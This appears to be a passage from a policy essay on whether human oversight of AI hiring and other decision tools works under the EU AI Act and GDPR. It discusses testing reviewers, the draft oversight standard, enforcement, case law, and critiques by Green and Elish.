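The recruiters pass the test when judged on the figures for everyone, because their review slightly reduces total errors. But it increases errors about women from 100 to 124. A provider that looked only at the last column would approve a safeguard that makes decisions about women worse, so the pass mark has to apply to each group separately.

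The test also shows how much work a precise experiment takes. With 100 planted faults per group, chance could explain a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the hit rates, but not the 22-point gap found here. To measure a gap to within 5 points, however, the provider would need about 700 planted faults per group, which means 28,000 outputs and 1,400 hours of work. The provider could sensibly run one large test and leave smaller checks to each employer, whose recruiters may be busier or less experienced than those in the test.

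Even a large test covers only the faults its designers thought to plant. Recruiters who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual, which is a reason to plant some faults in their ordinary work.

Baldini (2025), in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, suggests trying out oversight in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a new system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. According to European Parliament Research, every EU country should have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties begin for hiring tools. Baldini warns that authorities may grow too close to the companies they supervise. Publishing the pass mark before each test would make that easier to notice.

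### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could settle how much testing a provider has to do. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, sells the full draft but publishes its table of contents (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The table of contents lists three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Separate headings cover the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output, and how to bring the system to a safe state.

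"Testing for automation bias" has its own heading, which is promising because the Act mentions only awareness of it. But the clauses on awareness and testing start on the same page as the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed procedure. No heading mentions hit rates, a pass mark or differences between groups, although the text under the headings might.

The draft covers reviewers' independence only in its part on remote biometric identification, to which the Act's two-person rule applies. That part also has headings for reviewers' competence and for technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches. It would not cover the hiring tool.

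DIN says the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. This fits Article 14 but leaves much of the problem to employers, who decide how many outputs a recruiter must review in an hour. The contents do include measures for deployers to carry out, with a heading on limits to the remaining risk.

BSI, the British standards body, published the draft for comment on 30 July 2026, according to its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In Germany the public enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October. Anyone with an interest in a draft can comment at this stage, even without belonging to a national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. The committee then works through the comments before final validation. On 21 October European Parliament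 Research still listed the draft as in development. The separate conformity assessment framework was also still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

Once the standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed compliant. If the standard's clause on testing requires very little, an authority will find it hard to demand a proper experiment from a provider that has met the standard.

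### Who checks compliance

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of the hiring tool assesses it and declares that it complies, and nobody else has to inspect it before it goes on sale. An outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

Most enforcement will therefore come after the sale. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which can demand documents and data from a provider and order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to these authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request the documents, and ask for technical testing if the documents aren't enough to resolve the matter.

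An authority could expose the bias in the hiring tool by running matched CVs of men and women through it. This technical test could not show whether recruiters correct the bias, so the authority would also need either an experiment with recruiters or the employer's records of overrides and outcomes by group.

Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died. These incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt. An employer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority.

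This reporting duty works much better for a machine that injures someone than for a biased ranking. An injury is obvious on the day it happens, but an employer that never compares the results for men and women won't find any discrimination to report.

Breaches of the oversight duties carry the same maximum fines as breaches of the labelling rule for AI-written text. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Employers can also be fined as deployers. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a job centre might be fined for poor oversight in one country but not in another.

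### What a rejected applicant can ask

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply.

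This right could be effective against false information because it lets the person who knows the facts best check them. Suppose an employer tells a rejected applicant that the tool ranked her 40th, largely because of an eight-month employment gap. She knows at once that she was working during those months, while the recruiter would have had to open her CV to discover the mistake.

An explanation helps much less against the biased ranking, because an accurate account of why she ranked 40th doesn't show where an equally qualified man ranked. She also has to ask for the explanation, and Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision.

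### When human involvement counts as real

The General Data Protection Regulation already applies. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, allowing them only in certain cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A company can avoid these rules by involving a person in the decision, so courts have had to decide how much involvement is enough.

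In the SCHUFA case, a German bank refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, as Baum and Laux note. Without this ruling, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency that could would deny having made any decision.

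The same reasoning could apply to the hiring tool. If a recruiter opens only the 20 highest-ranked CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected every other applicant, however carefully the recruiter reads those 20.

A case about Uber drivers shows what a company has to prove about human review. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted the company's claim that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person, and Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge.

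These are sensible things to ask about, because a reviewer who has spoken to the driver has the kind of independent information that made overrides useful in child welfare.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act can protect people better than Article 22 because Article 14 requires effective oversight, whereas the wording of Article 22 only concerns whether a person took part. That is a fair reading of the two texts, but the difference is smaller in practice, because the Amsterdam court looked well beyond whether a person was present. Still, Article 22 stops protecting people once human involvement is real. If a recruiter honestly considers a biased ranking and then rejects an applicant, the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act at least gives that applicant a right to an explanation.

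Article 22 had not changed by mid-November 2026, although a change was under discussion. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package to amend the EU's data rules and the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The part on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection did not. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and would next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

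The Commission's proposal would allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That might make it easier for employers to defend automatic rejections. The package could also affect how workers find out what happened to them. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* collection, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used one of those rights, the right to request their own data, to defend themselves.

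### The objection that oversight legitimises flawed tools

All of this assumes that better rules can make oversight work, but Ben Green thinks the rules themselves can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. A government can then adopt a faulty or controversial tool, point to the official who supervises it, and avoid the question of whether it should use the tool at all. The vendor and the agency can also shift responsibility to the official when something goes wrong.

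For example, an employer might hesitate to buy a hiring tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but find it acceptable if the provider promises that a recruiter will review every ranking. The promise leaves the ranking as biased as before and makes the employer less likely to demand a better one.

Such promises are common. Langer and colleagues name Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, though in less specific terms than the EU does. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts, a more ordinary example in which reviewers have many cases and little time.

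Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania kept a tool from widening a racial gap, and teams in Colorado made better choices with a score than without one. These results could be cited as evidence that Green is too pessimistic about reviewers, but the workers had information that the tools lacked. Their success is a reason to require that reviewers have such information, and it does not support a policy that only requires a human reviewer.

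A better reply to Green is that the AI Act does not rely on oversight alone. Its other requirements still apply, so the provider of a hiring tool with badly biased rankings can't comply by adding a reviewer. This answers Green in principle, but in practice the provider assesses its own compliance and has an obvious interest in concluding that the remaining risk is small enough for a recruiter to handle.

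### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built and managed it.

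Elish's historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on misled them into thinking there was too much. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

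In a newer example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

A recruiter who has one minute per file and no CV on the screen could end up in a similar position, because the log contains only the recruiter's name. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

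Elish's argument concerns people with limited control over a system, so it doesn't clear every reviewer of blame. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, could easily have checked their citations. To judge a reviewer fairly, an investigator has to establish what the reviewer could see, how much time they had and what would have happened to them if they had said no.

The AI Act partly protects reviewers, because the fines for poor oversight fall on providers and deployers. But it does not stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter for missing a fault or for overriding the tool too often. The EU's directive on platform work, which member countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, goes further. It allows only a person to decide to close a worker's account, and it protects those who oversee the automated systems from dismissal and other punishment for doing that job.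 A similar rule in the AI Act would place little burden on employers and would help the reviewers who risk the most by overriding the tool.

Fines also don't compensate the applicant who lost a job. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a directive on AI liability. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. The rejected woman's best route is probably a discrimination claim against the employer. If she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, and showing that a recruiter approved the ranking isn't enough. To find those facts, she may again need a comparison with men, which no one has made.

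### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes keeping people in these decisions but moving the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting one, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Afterward, the agency would monitor how its staff override the algorithm.

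This would have exposed some past failures. A trial in a few Polish job centres could have shown within weeks that counsellors hardly ever changed a profile. The government could then have given counsellors more time, removed the on-screen warning or abandoned the system before introducing it nationwide.

If agencies apply the proposal only to AI, an agency that can't prove its oversight is effective may keep an older procedure that is worse. Officials who decide without any tool can be biased too, and nobody asks them for evidence before they start. An agency's evidence should therefore include a comparison with current practice, as in the Colorado trial.

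Laboratory results may also not hold in a busy office, so after adoption the agency would have to check outcomes as well as overrides.

Part of Green's proposal would fit existing EU law. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance, partly to find the most suitable measures against risk, and oversight is one of those measures. An authority could reasonably ask the provider of a hiring tool for a test with real recruiters, even though Article 14 does not mention such a test.

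Public approval is harder to apply to private companies. Voters can object to a job centre's algorithm, but they have no say in how a company screens applicants. A company has to inform its workers' representatives about a high-risk system, and in some countries they can negotiate over it. But applicants the hiring tool rejects never become workers there, so nobody represents them in those negotiations.
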